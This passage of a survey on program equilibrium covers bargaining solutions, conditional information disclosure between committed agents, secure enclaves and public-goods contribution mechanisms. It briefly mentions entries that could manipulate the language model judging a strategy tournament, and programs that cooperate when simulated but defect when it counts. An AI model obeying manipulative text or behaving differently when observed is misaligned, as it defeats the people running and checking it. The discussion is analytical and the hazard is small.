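where a is player 1's strategy and b is player 2's reply. Player 2 then proposes the outcome with the highest possible total, M, gives player 1 the S₁ it could have secured, and keeps M − S₁. Averaging over the coin toss, player 1 gets (M + S₁ − S₂)/2. The formula resembles Nash's, but with these surpluses in place of the threat payoffs. In the example, Alice's surplus is 7 and Bob's is 3, so Alice gets (10 + 7 − 3)/2 = 7.

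Diffractor calls a solution *threat-resistant* if it stays the same when every player receives buttons that destroy other players' payoffs. A player can press these buttons alongside any action without lowering their own payoff. The buttons do not change the ROSE value because destroying 5 units of player 2's payoff takes 5 off both the total and what player 2 could get by refusing to go along. Player 1 can extract the difference between the two, which stays the same.

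The ROSE value is less sensitive to small changes in Bob's preferences than the perhaps simpler rule of starting from his favourite action and splitting the gains equally. If vandalism paid Bob 3.01 instead of 2, it would become his favourite action, and Alice's payoff under the equal-split rule would fall from 5.5 to about 0.5. Under the ROSE value, it would fall only from 7 to 6.99.

Diffractor acknowledges that a threatener can still gain under the ROSE value by making a conditional threat, one that takes effect only if the victim refuses. Most real threats are of this kind, whereas the buttons do the same damage however the victim responds. The threatener's gain depends on how much the threatened action benefits the threatener, not on how much it hurts the victim.

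The standard may still be unfair. One reader imagined a baker who has already baked some bread and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away. The ROSE value gives the baker almost nothing, because he has no better use for the bread. The reader suggested that the baker agree on a price with Alice before he starts baking.

For three or more players, Diffractor first tried combining the two-player solution with the Shapley value, which gives each player the average amount they add when players join the group in random order. But suppose one player can ruin a project that the others value highly, and loses 1 by leaving it alone. In a large group, this method gives that player almost −1, so they would do better to ruin the project and get 0. Diffractor's final version puts the players in a random order of initiative and guarantees each at least what they could secure alone.

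If players cannot pay each other, a game can have several ROSE solutions, and the players may disagree about which to use. Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over the choice, leaving less to argue about each round, but has not proved that this works. Another reader objected that one obstinate player could still threaten everything over the small amount left.

### Opponents who do not respond to incentives

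Refusing an unfair demand deters only an opponent who would ask for less to avoid a refusal. If the opponent has already submitted "always demand 6", refusing one time in six lowers your average from 4 to 3.33 without changing the demand. Armstrong's rule does not help either, because the only way to hold this opponent to 5 is to refuse the deal.

The policy can still be worthwhile if enough opponents do respond. Suppose a fraction r of opponents would demand 5 from a program that resists and 6 from one that gives in, while the rest always demand 6. Giving in always gets you 4. Resisting gets you an average of 5r + 3.33(1 − r), which is more than 4 when r is above 2/5.

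DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that advocates of fair demands take such responsiveness for granted. You commit to your policy without adapting it to the other side's, to avoid being exploited. The other side may reason the same way and commit to a large demand, hoping you will give in. Fair demands would then solve the problem only if nearly everyone made them, and DiGiovanni sees little reason to expect this. Two highly capable systems might follow the same theory of rational choice but model the situation differently, or have learned to bargain against different opponents.

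Yudkowsky's descending lists share a weakness that DiGiovanni finds in renegotiation. By making conflict less dangerous, they may encourage larger demands, so a party that expects its opponent to back down may refuse to use them.

DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but his criticism is that incentives alone do not guarantee this. He does not conclude that extreme demands will be common, since fair demands are safer because more kinds of opponent accept them.

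### A tournament for readable strategies

*The Open Strategy Dictator Game* (2025) invites people to test ideas like these against each other. It was inspired by Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament, in which programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and tit for tat won. Those programs could not read each other's code. In the new tournament, each entrant describes a strategy in a few paragraphs of ordinary English, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts on the description.

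In each pair of strategies, one is the dictator and divides a fixed sum, and the other has to accept the result. The model reads both strategies before dividing the money. Every strategy plays against every other and takes both roles many times over the tournament, so a dictator can reward or punish a recipient for how generous the recipient's strategy would be as dictator.

The score for each game is the logarithm of the share received, which penalizes unequal divisions. Over two games with the roles reversed, a strategy's total score rises with the product of its two shares. If both dictators give half, each strategy has a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A strategy that keeps 60% does better against one that always gives half, with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. But if the other strategy copies it and also keeps 60%, both get 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Simple copying therefore satisfies Yudkowsky's principle here,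 since the greedy strategy gets less than it would from equal splits.

If a language model is used, an entrant could win without regard to fairness by writing a "strategy" that manipulates any model that reads it into handing over the money. A commenter predicted that the most successful entries would do this, and suggested using programs instead. According to a reply, people review the entries by hand and reject clear attempts at manipulation, and programs proved unworkable because it is too hard to write one that can analyse another program complex enough to do its own analysis. That may be true of programs that try to understand each other's code, but Oesterheld's simulating program avoids the problem by running its opponent.

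## Private information and conditional disclosure

Reading or running an opponent's program shows how it turns facts into actions, but not necessarily what the facts are. A program might contain the line "if my army is strong, demand 0.8; otherwise demand 0.4" and take the army's strength as a private input that never appears in its code. Costs and valuations can stay hidden in the same way.

Economists call a player's private facts the player's *type*, and they call a game with private types a *Bayesian game*. Each player knows their own type, and all players start from the same probabilities for everyone's types. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, no player of any type can expect to gain by changing strategy. To keep their type secret, a player has to submit the same program text whatever their type, since a text that only strong players submit would reveal their strength.

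### A fight over a prize

Suppose A and B both claim a prize worth 1. A is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. Only A knows which. B offers A a share of the prize, and if A refuses, they fight, which reduces each player's payoff by 0.1.

A strong A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, and a weak A expects 0.3. B therefore has two sensible offers:

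- Both types accept 0.7, which leaves B with 0.3.
- Only a weak A accepts 0.3, which leaves B with 0.7. A strong A fights, and B expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. B's average is 0.4.

B does better by offering 0.3, so they fight half the time. If A is strong with probability q, the low offer gives B 0.7 − 0.6q on average, which is more than 0.3 whenever q is below 2/3.

An outcome is *ex post efficient* if it is Pareto-efficient given the players' actual types. A fight is never ex post efficient, because it wastes 0.2. When a strong A fights, A expects 0.7 and B expects 0.1, but both would do better with a peaceful split that gives A 0.8 and B 0.2.

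B could avoid the fight by offering more to a strong A, but a weak A would then claim to be strong too. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) use a similar model of war to study how players can use programs to address this problem. They describe their work as the first on program equilibrium with private information.

### When silence is bad news

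Suppose A can prove its strength, for example by letting in B's inspectors. If a strong A does so, B offers 0.7 and A accepts. B can then infer that an A who gives no proof is weak, so it offers 0.3, which a weak A accepts. They never fight, and B's average rises from 0.4 to 0.5. A strong A gets 0.7 with or without the inspection, so B may have to offer slightly more than 0.7 to make disclosure worthwhile.

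This process is called *unravelling*, and with more types it happens in steps. Suppose a seller's item is worth 4, 6 or 8 to a buyer, with equal probability, and the buyer pays its expected value. If no seller shows a certificate of quality, the buyer pays 6. A seller whose item is worth 8 therefore shows one. The buyer now expects an item without a certificate to be worth 5, so a seller whose item is worth 6 shows one too. The buyer then pays 4 for an item without a certificate, since only the worst items lack one. The buyer learns every item's value, although nobody forced the sellers to reveal anything.

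Unravelling can stop early if proof is expensive. If a certificate costs 1.5, the seller of the best item still gains by showing it, but the seller of the middle item prefers to stay silent and get 5 rather than 4.5.

It can also fail if the other side doubts that proof is available. Suppose a strong A can prove its strength only 80% of the time. B still takes silence as a sign of weakness and offers 0.3, so a strong A without proof fights, which happens in 10% of all cases. If A can never prove its strength, B learns nothing from silence, and they again fight half the time.

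### Facts that help an attacker

Proof can also reveal too much. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, the inspectors who assess the army also discover a weak point in the country's defences. Suppose A's weak point is in one of two places, and B can make a sneak attack on either, whether or not they fight over the prize. If B attacks the right place, B gains 0.05 and A loses 0.2. If B attacks the wrong place, B loses 0.1. B would lose 0.025 on average if it had to guess, so it does not attack.

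If a strong A lets the inspectors in, B offers 0.7 but also attacks the weak point, leaving A with 0.5. A does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting, which yields 0.7. Since both types of A now keep the inspectors out, B learns nothing from being refused, and A and B again fight half the time.

If A could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, unravelling would work as before. But even a player who can choose exactly what to reveal may have reason to withhold information. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, gives the example of a village at the foot of a mountain, with its warriors camped somewhere on the slopes. The higher the camp, the stronger the warriors. An attacker wants to land troops close to the camp, while the villagers want the troops to land as far from the village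 as possible.

If the villagers say nothing, the attacker aims for the average position of the camps that might be hidden. Villagers with a lower camp prefer to stay silent, because the troops then land further up the mountain. On a scale of strength from 0 to 1, only villages above about 0.38 disclose their position. The attacker knows that a silent village is relatively weak and offers it none of the disputed territory, so every silent village fights.

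*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) compares a player who can commit to a disclosure rule in advance with one who can only decide what to withhold after learning the facts. The player who commits never does worse and may do better, and the paper identifies conditions under which both do equally well.

### Commitment without proof

What can commitment achieve if nobody can prove anything? Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, extends the commitment folk theorem to games with private information. Players choose their commitments after learning their types. They can reach exactly the payoffs that meet three conditions:

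- The payoffs are feasible.
- They are *interim individually rational*. Each type of each player expects at least as much as that type could secure if the others punished the player without knowing the player's type.
- They are *incentive compatible*. No player can gain by acting as if they were a different type.

In the fight over the prize (without the weak point), the harshest punishment B can inflict on A is to offer nothing. A then fights and expects 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. The harshest punishment A can inflict on B is to refuse every offer, which leaves B with an average of (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3. An agreement must give each player at least these payoffs.

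B can inflict the same punishment without knowing whether A is strong or weak. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, call this a *uniform punishment* and note that auctions and competition between a few large firms often allow one. They also show that repeating a game is a poor substitute for commitment when players have private information. If players know their own payoffs and uniform punishments are available, infinite repetition can achieve only outcomes that satisfy Forges's three conditions. It may not achieve all of them, and some repeated games have no equilibrium.

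Incentive compatibility is hard to satisfy in the fight over the prize. If a peaceful agreement gave a strong A more than a weak A, a weak A would claim to be strong. Both types must therefore get the same share, and it must be at least 0.7 or a strong A would fight. That leaves B at most 0.3, which is the least B would accept when the two types are equally likely. So the only possible peaceful agreement gives A 0.7 and B 0.3.

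A can reach it with a program that refuses any offer below 0.7, whether A is strong or weak. If B reads this program, B can do no better than offer 0.7. But if A is more likely to be weak than strong, B expects more than 0.3 from fighting, so no peaceful agreement satisfies all three conditions.

### Disclosure on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton add devices that can disclose a player's type, depending on which devices the others have submitted. In the version of the fight with a weak point, the two sides could submit these devices:

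- A's device checks whether B has submitted the agreed device. If so, it discloses A's strength and weak point and accepts the agreed share. Otherwise it discloses nothing and refuses every offer.
- B's device checks whether A has submitted the agreed device. If so, it offers a strong A 0.8 and a weak A 0.4, and leaves the weak point alone. Otherwise it offers nothing.

A and B never fight, and B averages 0.4. Neither side gains by submitting any other device. B would learn nothing and have to fight, for an average of 0.3. A strong A would get 0.7 instead of 0.8, and a weak A would get 0.3 instead of 0.4.

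This agreement is not incentive compatible, because a weak A would like to be treated as strong. But B's device acts on verified facts, so a weak A cannot gain by pretending to be strong.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players with such devices can reach every payoff that is feasible and interim individually rational, and no others. Every ex post efficient payoff that gives each type its minimum is therefore available. The theorem needs four things:

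- Players can prove their types.
- Each player can at least choose between disclosing everything and disclosing nothing, separately for each recipient.
- The devices bind the players, including to punishments that hurt the punisher.
- All devices can read a shared random signal.

With three or more players, those who keep to the agreement use devices that disclose their types to each other but not to a deviator. These players need each other's information to coordinate the punishment, which might not work if the deviator had that information too. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, Peters and Szentes had earlier studied devices that disclose types unconditionally, but such devices leave the punishers open to exploitation and can sustain fewer payoffs.

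The table, based on DiGiovanni and Clifton's 2022 version, shows which payoffs committed players can reach, depending on what they can disclose.

| Ability to disclose | Conditions, besides being feasible and interim individually rational |
|---|---|
| None (Forges) | Incentive compatible |
| Everything or nothing, unconditionally | All types unravel, or the payoff is incentive compatible |
| Any part, unconditionally | All types unravel, or the payoff is incentive compatible for the facts that stay hidden |
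| Everything or nothing, on condition | None |

The difference can be illustrated by an auction in which two firms both pay their bids but only the higher bidder gets the good. Each firm has a private valuation of the good, and any valuation between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In one equilibrium of the ordinary game, neither firm discloses its valuation, and a firm with valuation s bids s²/2. A firm with a valuation of 0.8 wins 80% of the time and bids 0.32, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.32.

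With commitment but no disclosure, the firms could agree to bid nothing and choose the winner by coin toss. The same firm would then expect to gain 0.4. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher valuation can make a token bid while the other bids nothing, which raises the expected gain of the firm in our example to almost 0.64. On average, the two firms together gain 1/3 in the ordinary equilibrium, 1/2 with the coin toss and nearly 2/3 with conditional disclosure.

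Some firms prefer the coin to conditional disclosure. A firm with a valuation of 0.3 expects 0.15 from the coin but less than 0.09 from disclosure, because it rarely has the higher valuation. The theorem allows both agreements.

### Conditional disclosure by simulation

Like CliqueBots, the devices in the theorem cooperate only with the exact devices agreed on. DiGiovanni and Clifton offer a more flexible program based on Oesterheld's simulating program.

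Oesterheld's program ends the chain of simulations by occasionally cooperating without checking. Private information makes this harder, because the agreed action depends on the other players' types. For example, B cannot give A the agreed share without first learning whether A is strong or weak.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's program accepts two kinds of call. A *disclosure call* returns the set of players the program discloses its owner's type to, and an *action call* returns an action in the base game. Each level of simulation has a shared random number between 0 and 1, and a call can read the numbers for its own level and the next. The threshold ε is a small number such as 0.05.

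A disclosure call works as follows:

1. If its own level's number is below ε, it discloses to everyone without running any other program.
2. Otherwise it runs the other programs to see whether they disclose and how they act. If they all disclose and take the agreed actions, it discloses to everyone.
3. If not, it discloses only to players who disclose to it and are carrying out the punishment. If the next level's number is below ε, it is enough that they disclose to it.

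An action call works as follows:

1. If the next level's number is below ε, it runs shortened versions of the other players' disclosure calls, which stop as soon as they try to run another program. It takes the agreed action if everyone discloses and otherwise punishes.
2. If the next level's number is not below ε, it runs the full disclosure calls and punishes if anyone refuses to disclose.
3. If everyone discloses and its own level's number is below ε, it takes the agreed action. Otherwise it also runs the other players' action calls, and takes the agreed action only if they all do.

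When every player submits this program, the simulations end no later than when two consecutive levels have numbers below ε. Every call at the first of these levels discloses or takes the agreed action. The calls at each level above get this result from their simulations and do the same, up to the real programs. The players therefore carry out the agreement with certainty.

The programs must share their random numbers because each program runs several others, so the simulated programs multiply exponentially from level to level. If each drew its own number, a huge group of them would all have to draw a small one at the same time for the simulations to stop. The programs also must not know which level they are on. Otherwise a program could cooperate when simulated and defect when its action counted.

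If one player submits a different program, the simulations still end, provided that this program halts whenever the programs it runs do. But the equilibrium is only approximate. If the number for either of the first two levels is below ε, the other programs may cooperate with the deviator without a full check. Let ū be the highest payoff any player can get. A deviator can then gain at most

δ = ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1).

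A smaller ε reduces this gain but makes the simulations longer. The table assumes that ū is 1.

| ε | Most a deviator can gain | Average number of levels before two numbers in a row are below ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.235 | 110 |
| 0.05 | 0.108 | 420 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 10,100 |

The proof guarantees only that the simulations eventually end. The number of simulated programs can grow exponentially, so even 110 levels could be far too many to run in practice.

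If the program draws a small number, it may also disclose its owner's type to a deviator. The formula limits the deviator's gain, but the owner can lose more than that. In the fight over the prize, if the weak point leaked, B would gain 0.05 and A would lose 0.2. The program can also occasionally punish a player who would have cooperated, because it cuts some simulations short.

### Keeping the facts out of the code

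Conditional disclosure is useless if the other side can find the private facts in the source code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping these facts in a separate module, so that a player can reveal the code for its strategy without revealing them. This may be impossible for a neural network whose parameters mix the facts with the strategy.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have language models write strategies as ordinary code instead of storing them in a network's parameters. This might make the separation easier, but they assume that every player can observe the full state of the game, so their experiments do not test this.

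DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest using a secure box. Each AI agent puts a copy of itself in the box, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report only the actions and disclosures that the agents' commitment devices select. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for selling inventions. An investor will not pay for an idea without seeing it, but can use it without paying once the inventor has revealed it. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) sums up the inventor's side of the deadlock as "I won't tell you until you pay".

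In Stephenson and colleagues' solution, the inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into a *trusted execution environment*, hardware designed to keep data secret while a program uses it. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the two agents negotiate a price. If they agree, the system releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either agent ends the negotiation, the system deletes everything.

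Suppose an idea is worth 0.8 with the investor's help and 0.4 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the inventor keeps it secret and gets 0.4, while the investor gets nothing. In the secure environment, they split the extra 0.4 equally, so the inventor gets 0.6 and the investor gets 0.2. *Security awareness in LLM agents* concludes that the inventor should then tell the agent to disclose everything.

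The hardware is not perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several providers, k of whom would have to collude to steal it. If p is the probability of detecting each provider's breach and C is the penalty, the secret is safe up to a value of

Φ = kC(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1/2 and k = 3, the limit is 21 times the penalty. But an earlier line of the derivation uses pᵏ as the probability of detection, which would make it about 0.43 times the penalty. The arrangement's safety therefore depends heavily on whether detecting one breach is enough to punish all the colluders.

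An inventor whose idea is worth more than the limit can still reveal part of it. If the limit in the example were 0.6, the inventor would disclose 0.6 and get 0.45 for it. The remaining 0.2 would be worth 0.1 to the inventor without the investor, bringing the inventor's total to 0.55. The investor would get 0.15.

The agents may also misjudge the price. Stephenson and colleagues find that giving the investor's agent a spending limit and the inventor's agent a right of refusal preserves most of the gains from trade.

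Secrecy can also prevent trade when there is no idea to steal. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that bargaining cannot always be efficient if a seller's cost and a buyer's valuation are private. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) puts language-model agents in this situation and varies what they know about each other. In one condition, one agent receives full information and the other is not told that it has. The experimenters decide what to disclose, so the agents cannot withhold facts or disclose them conditionally.

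## Public goods: contributing on condition that others do

When two players bargain, a program that refuses an unfair deal affects only the two of them. In a larger group, refusing to cooperate with a free rider also hurts everyone who was willing to contribute.

Suppose the four players in the public goods game each have one unit, instead of 10, to keep or contribute. Contributions still double in value and everyone shares the result equally, so each contribution returns 0.5 to every player, including the contributor.

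| Number of contributors | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | – |

A player who contributes gives up 1 unit and gets back only 0.5 from it. In the base game, all four players therefore keep their unit and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if everyone contributed.

### Strict and lenient conditions

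The players could submit any of three programs:

- *All-or-nothing*: contribute only if all the others run this same program.
- *Threshold*: contribute if at least two others will.
- *Never*: keep the unit whatever the others do.

The threshold program needs one more rule. If all four players submit it, their conditions are consistent both with everyone contributing and with nobody contributing. We assume that the programs settle on the largest group of contributors whose conditions all hold, and we leave aside how a program checks several others at once.

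| Programs submitted | Contributors | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Four all-or-nothing | 4 | 2 each |
| Three all-or-nothing, one never | 0 | 1 each |
| Four threshold | 4 | 2 each |
| Three threshold, one never | 3 | 1.5 for each contributor, 2.5 for the outsider |
| Two threshold, two never | 0 | 1 each |

Four all-or-nothing programs form a program equilibrium for the same reason that two CliqueBots do. A player who submits any other text gets at most 1 instead of 2.

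But a single player who submits a different text also reduces everyone else's payoff to 1, even if the difference is only a typo. If each player independently has a 5% chance of submitting a different text, all four texts match 81% of the time. In a group of 20, all the texts match only 36% of the time.

If one player is an outsider, the other three threshold programs still contribute, because each has two other contributors. Their owners get 1.5, while the outsider gets 2.5 instead of the 2 that everyone would get from full contribution. Every player has this incentive to leave, so four threshold programs are not an equilibrium.

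Three threshold programs and one "never" form an equilibrium. The outsider, who submits "never", would lose 0.5 by joining. If a contributor left, the two remaining threshold programs would stop contributing, so the player who left would get 1 instead of 1.5. There are four such equilibria, one for each possible outsider, and each player prefers the one in which they stay out.

A player can even become the outsider by accident. Suppose one player submits the all-or-nothing program and the other three submit the threshold program. The all-or-nothing program finds no match, so it keeps its unit. The other three programs still contribute, and the player who submitted the all-or-nothing program gets 2.5.

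### The contest to stay out

The players now face something like a four-player game of Chicken. One player can safely stay out, but if two do, nobody contributes and everyone gets 1.

Suppose each player submits the threshold program with probability p and "never" otherwise. The choice affects a player's own payoff in only two cases. If all three others join, joining as well costs 0.5. If exactly two others join, joining gains 0.5, because it brings the group up to three. Players are indifferent when these cases are equally likely:

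p³ = 3p²(1 − p), so p = 3/4.

At least three players then join 74% of the time, and each player averages 1.63. A shared lottery to choose the outsider would raise the average to (3 × 1.5 + 2.5)/4 = 1.75. This is still less than 2 because the outsider's unit isn't doubled.

Economists know this as the problem of voluntary participation. According to the Coase theorem, people who can make and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that if agreements are truly voluntary, people first decide whether to take part, and only the participants then bargain. In the four-player game, a group of three or four participants would agree to contribute, but a group of two would have nothing to gain, so bargaining would produce the same results as the threshold programs.

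In their own public goods model, Dixit and Olson find outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. Even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

The game also becomes much less efficient with many more than four players. With 100 players and the same doubling, each contribution returns 0.02 to each player. At least 51 players have to contribute before they do better than keeping their units. If exactly 51 do, they get 1.02 each and the other 49 get 2.02 each. If the players again choose at random, each joins with a probability of about 2% in equilibrium, so the group almost never reaches 51.

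Climate treaties have a similar structure, since countries that do not sign still benefit when the members cut their emissions. A coalition is *stable* if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the 100-player game, the coalition of 51 is stable. If a member left, contributions would stop and that member would lose 0.02, while an outsider who joined would get 1.04 instead of 2.02. The total payoff is 151, compared with 200 if everyone contributed.

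If people decide one after another, they may race to refuse. McEvoy (2009), in *Not it*, explains that in theory, people should try to be among the first to opt out of a voluntary coalition, so that those still undecided have to bear the cost. In the four-player game, the first player to commit publicly to "never" leaves the other three to choose between 1.5 each and 1 each. Submitting programs simultaneously prevents this race, but each player still has to guess who will stay out.

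Excluding outsiders from the good does not always help. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples in which some people profit by staying away until others have provided the good, then negotiating for access.

Real people may be more willing to take part than these calculations suggest. In an experiment based on Dixit and Olson's game, Hong and Lim (2016) found that outcomes fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly with more players.

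### Tolerating an outsider some of the time

A program could combine the two conditions by refusing at random, as programs can do in bargaining to make unfair demands unprofitable. When there is one outsider, the other three programs read a shared random number, so that all three contribute with probability r and all three keep their units with probability 1 − r.

The outsider then averages 1 + 1.5r, and the other three average 1 + 0.5r. If r is just under 2/3, the outsider gets just under 2 and would do slightly better by joining. The other three get about 1.33, which is less than the 1.5 they would get by always contributing but more than they would get from the all-or-nothing program.

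Four programs of this kind are in equilibrium, and one player's mistake no longer makes the others lose everything. But if a player is committed to never contributing, whatever the others do, random refusal only adds to the others' losses.

### Matching conditions in the laboratory

People can submit conditions like these without writing programs. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a mechanism in which each person names a number k and promises to contribute if at least k people contribute in total. A computer then finds the largest group of contributors that satisfies everyone's condition.

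One way to find this group is to start with everyone and repeatedly remove anyone whose condition fails. Suppose three people will each contribute if at least two others do, a fourth will contribute if at least four others do, and a fifth refuses. The computer removes the fifth person, which leaves the fourth with only three others, so it removes the fourth too. The remaining three each have two others, so they contribute.

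*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested the mechanism with 195 participants in fixed groups of five. In each of 20 periods, everyone had 10 points to keep or invest, and each investment paid 6 points to every member of the group. Some groups used the mechanism, with conditions based on the number of *other* contributors, while members of the remaining groups could only contribute or refuse.

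In one version of the experiment, everyone knew that all members benefited equally. In the other, each person had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and only that person knew whether they would benefit.

The mechanism has many equilibria, including one in which nobody contributes, so Reischmann bases his prediction on how people adjust their messages over time. He assumes that they avoid changes that would immediately make them worse off, and that they avoid *exploitable* messages, which could oblige them to contribute in an outcome worse for them than the current one.

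If three of five people contribute, they get 18 points each, while the two who refuse get 28. Either of those two can safely replace refusal with the rule "contribute if all four others do", because full contribution would give everyone 30. Nothing changes if only one of them switches, but if both do, all five contribute.

The process can also stop at four contributors. They then get 24 each and the outsider gets 34, so the outsider has no reason to join. Reischmann counts this outcome as Pareto-efficient because he rules out side payments. Staying out can therefore still be an advantage under the mechanism, but the theory predicts that at most one person who benefits from the project will stay out.

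The table shows average contribution rates over the last ten periods. The second row counts only people who could benefit from the project.

| Version | With conditional offers | Without conditional offers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits | 93% | 60% |
| Some may not benefit | 81% | 53% |

In the first version, every group that used the mechanism had four or five contributors in each of the last four periods. In the second, contributions fell sharply at the end. Some participants tried to free-ride in groups whose agreement depended on them, and everyone else's contributions collapsed too.

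Across both versions, 14 of the 20 groups with conditional offers settled on a stable outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient. The theory predicted the groups' messages less accurately than their outcomes. More than 90% of messages were consistent with the first assumption, but only about half were also unexploitable.

Without conditional offers, contributions declined over time, as they usually do in such experiments. Many people make their contributions conditional even without a mechanism for conditional offers. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) report a classification in which 38.8% of participants match the average contribution of others almost exactly. If some people give less, those who match them give less too, and the average falls further.

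### Agreements that need everyone's consent

In *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (2022), Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues tested an agreement much like the all-or-nothing program and noted its similarity to Tennenholtz's program equilibrium. They put 96 students into groups of four for ten periods. Each student had 20 points, and every point contributed gave each group member 0.4 points.

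In every period, the students said whether they consented to an agreement and chose what to contribute if it failed. The agreement took effect only if all four consented. In half of the groups, it committed each student to contribute all 20 of their points, which gave each of them 32, and in the other half it committed them to contribute 10, which gave each of them 26.

About 80% of students consented at first in both versions. If they had decided independently, only 41% of groups would have reached an agreement. Consent then increased in the version with full contributions, and 10 of the 12 groups reached agreement in more than half of the periods, compared with only 5 of 12 in the version with half contributions.

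All four students would have done better by abandoning the smaller agreement together and contributing everything. Some of those who refused the agreement contributed more than 10 points themselves, perhaps to suggest this, but without a binding agreement these larger contributions declined.

These results suggest that the all-or-nothing program's fragility matters less when people can try again. If an agreement fails, they lose one period, and those who refused can then see what they lost. Players can't learn this way in a program game played only once.

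### Raising contributions without risking the agreement

If people can choose how much to contribute, one conditional offer per person may not be enough. Suppose each person contributes 5 units on condition that the others do, but they would all prefer that everyone contribute 10. Anyone who replaces their offer with "10 if the others give 10" breaks the existing agreement unless everyone else switches at the same time.

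Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, therefore let each person submit two offers, so that everyone can keep the old offer and add the new one. If someone does not add the new offer, the agreement to contribute 5 still stands.

Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, extends the method to cases such as climate treaties, in which countries can contribute in several ways at once. Each country could pass a law that binds it to act if the others do enough, so no central authority would have to enforce the treaty. The mechanism works in rounds:

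1. Each player submits two conditional offers.
2. The mechanism randomly picks an outcome that satisfies at least one offer from every player. If there is none, the players carry on as they would without an agreement.
3. The mechanism rewrites both of each player's offers to match the outcome and shows everyone the rewritten offers. Players can change their own before the next round.

Oechssler proves that contributions eventually become Pareto-efficient if players make only changes that are safe in Reischmann's sense. The proof also assumes that players expect each other to stick to the rewritten offers, although nobody has to. If the players use the mechanism only once, they may still fail to agree.

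Oechssler's paper, which is marked "very preliminary", also reports that the mechanism worked in groups of 15 in a laboratory study by other researchers. Oechssler helped run a fundraiser for Ukraine in which people promised to give a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised the same amount or more. It raised more than €60,000.

### Intentions that may leak

People may contribute even without a mechanism or readable code, because they suspect that others can guess what they are about to do. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) studies players who believe that a decision to defect might show, for example in their face or behaviour.

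In the model, a player who intends to contribute considers keeping the money instead. The player believes that each other person would contribute with probability β. If the player decides to keep it, each of the others independently notices with probability α and then contributes nothing.

Let N be the number of players and ρ the return to each player from each unit contributed. Keeping the unit saves 1 but loses the player's own return of ρ, for a net gain of 1 − ρ. It also puts the others' contributions at risk. Each of the N − 1 others would have contributed with probability β and withdraws with probability α, which costs the player ρ each time. Contributing is therefore better if

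αβρ(N − 1) > 1 − ρ.

In the four-player game, ρ is 0.5, so αβ has to be more than 1/3. A player who thinks each of the others is 80% likely to contribute will also contribute if each of them has more than about a 42% chance of noticing a change of plan.

Capraro and Halpern conclude that contributing becomes easier to justify as the group grows, because more people might notice a player's failure to contribute and withdraw their own contributions. This assumes that each contribution returns the same amount to every player, whatever the group's size. If contributions instead double in total value and are split among the group, contributing becomes harder to justify as the group grows.

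| Players | Minimum αβ if each unit returns 0.5 to everyone | Minimum αβ if contributions double in total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The model fits six patterns that other researchers had found in experiments on four games. For example, people contribute more in public goods games when the return is higher and when the group is larger, but cooperation in price competition falls as the number of firms grows.

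Several other theories fail to explain all six patterns. A well-known model of inequality aversion, for example, makes no clear prediction about the effect of group size in the public goods game. But a model by Charness and Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, explains all six without assuming any leaks.

Other evidence comes from a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Shafir and Tversky. When people knew what the other player had chosen, 90% defected, compared with 63% when they did not know. The model predicts this because a leak cannot change a choice the other player has already made.

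Most of these experiments are anonymous and run on computers, so nothing can leak. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring their beliefs from everyday life, where leaks are common. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether people hold such beliefs and how large α is.

Readable code would make α equal to 1 if every program that detected a free rider stopped contributing, as the all-or-nothing program does. Three threshold programs would detect a single free rider just as reliably but contribute anyway, so the free rider would lose nothing by having readable code.

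## Agreements that several players can upset together

In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own program. Two or more players might still gain by changing their programs together, as a *coalition*.

### Strong equilibrium and the core

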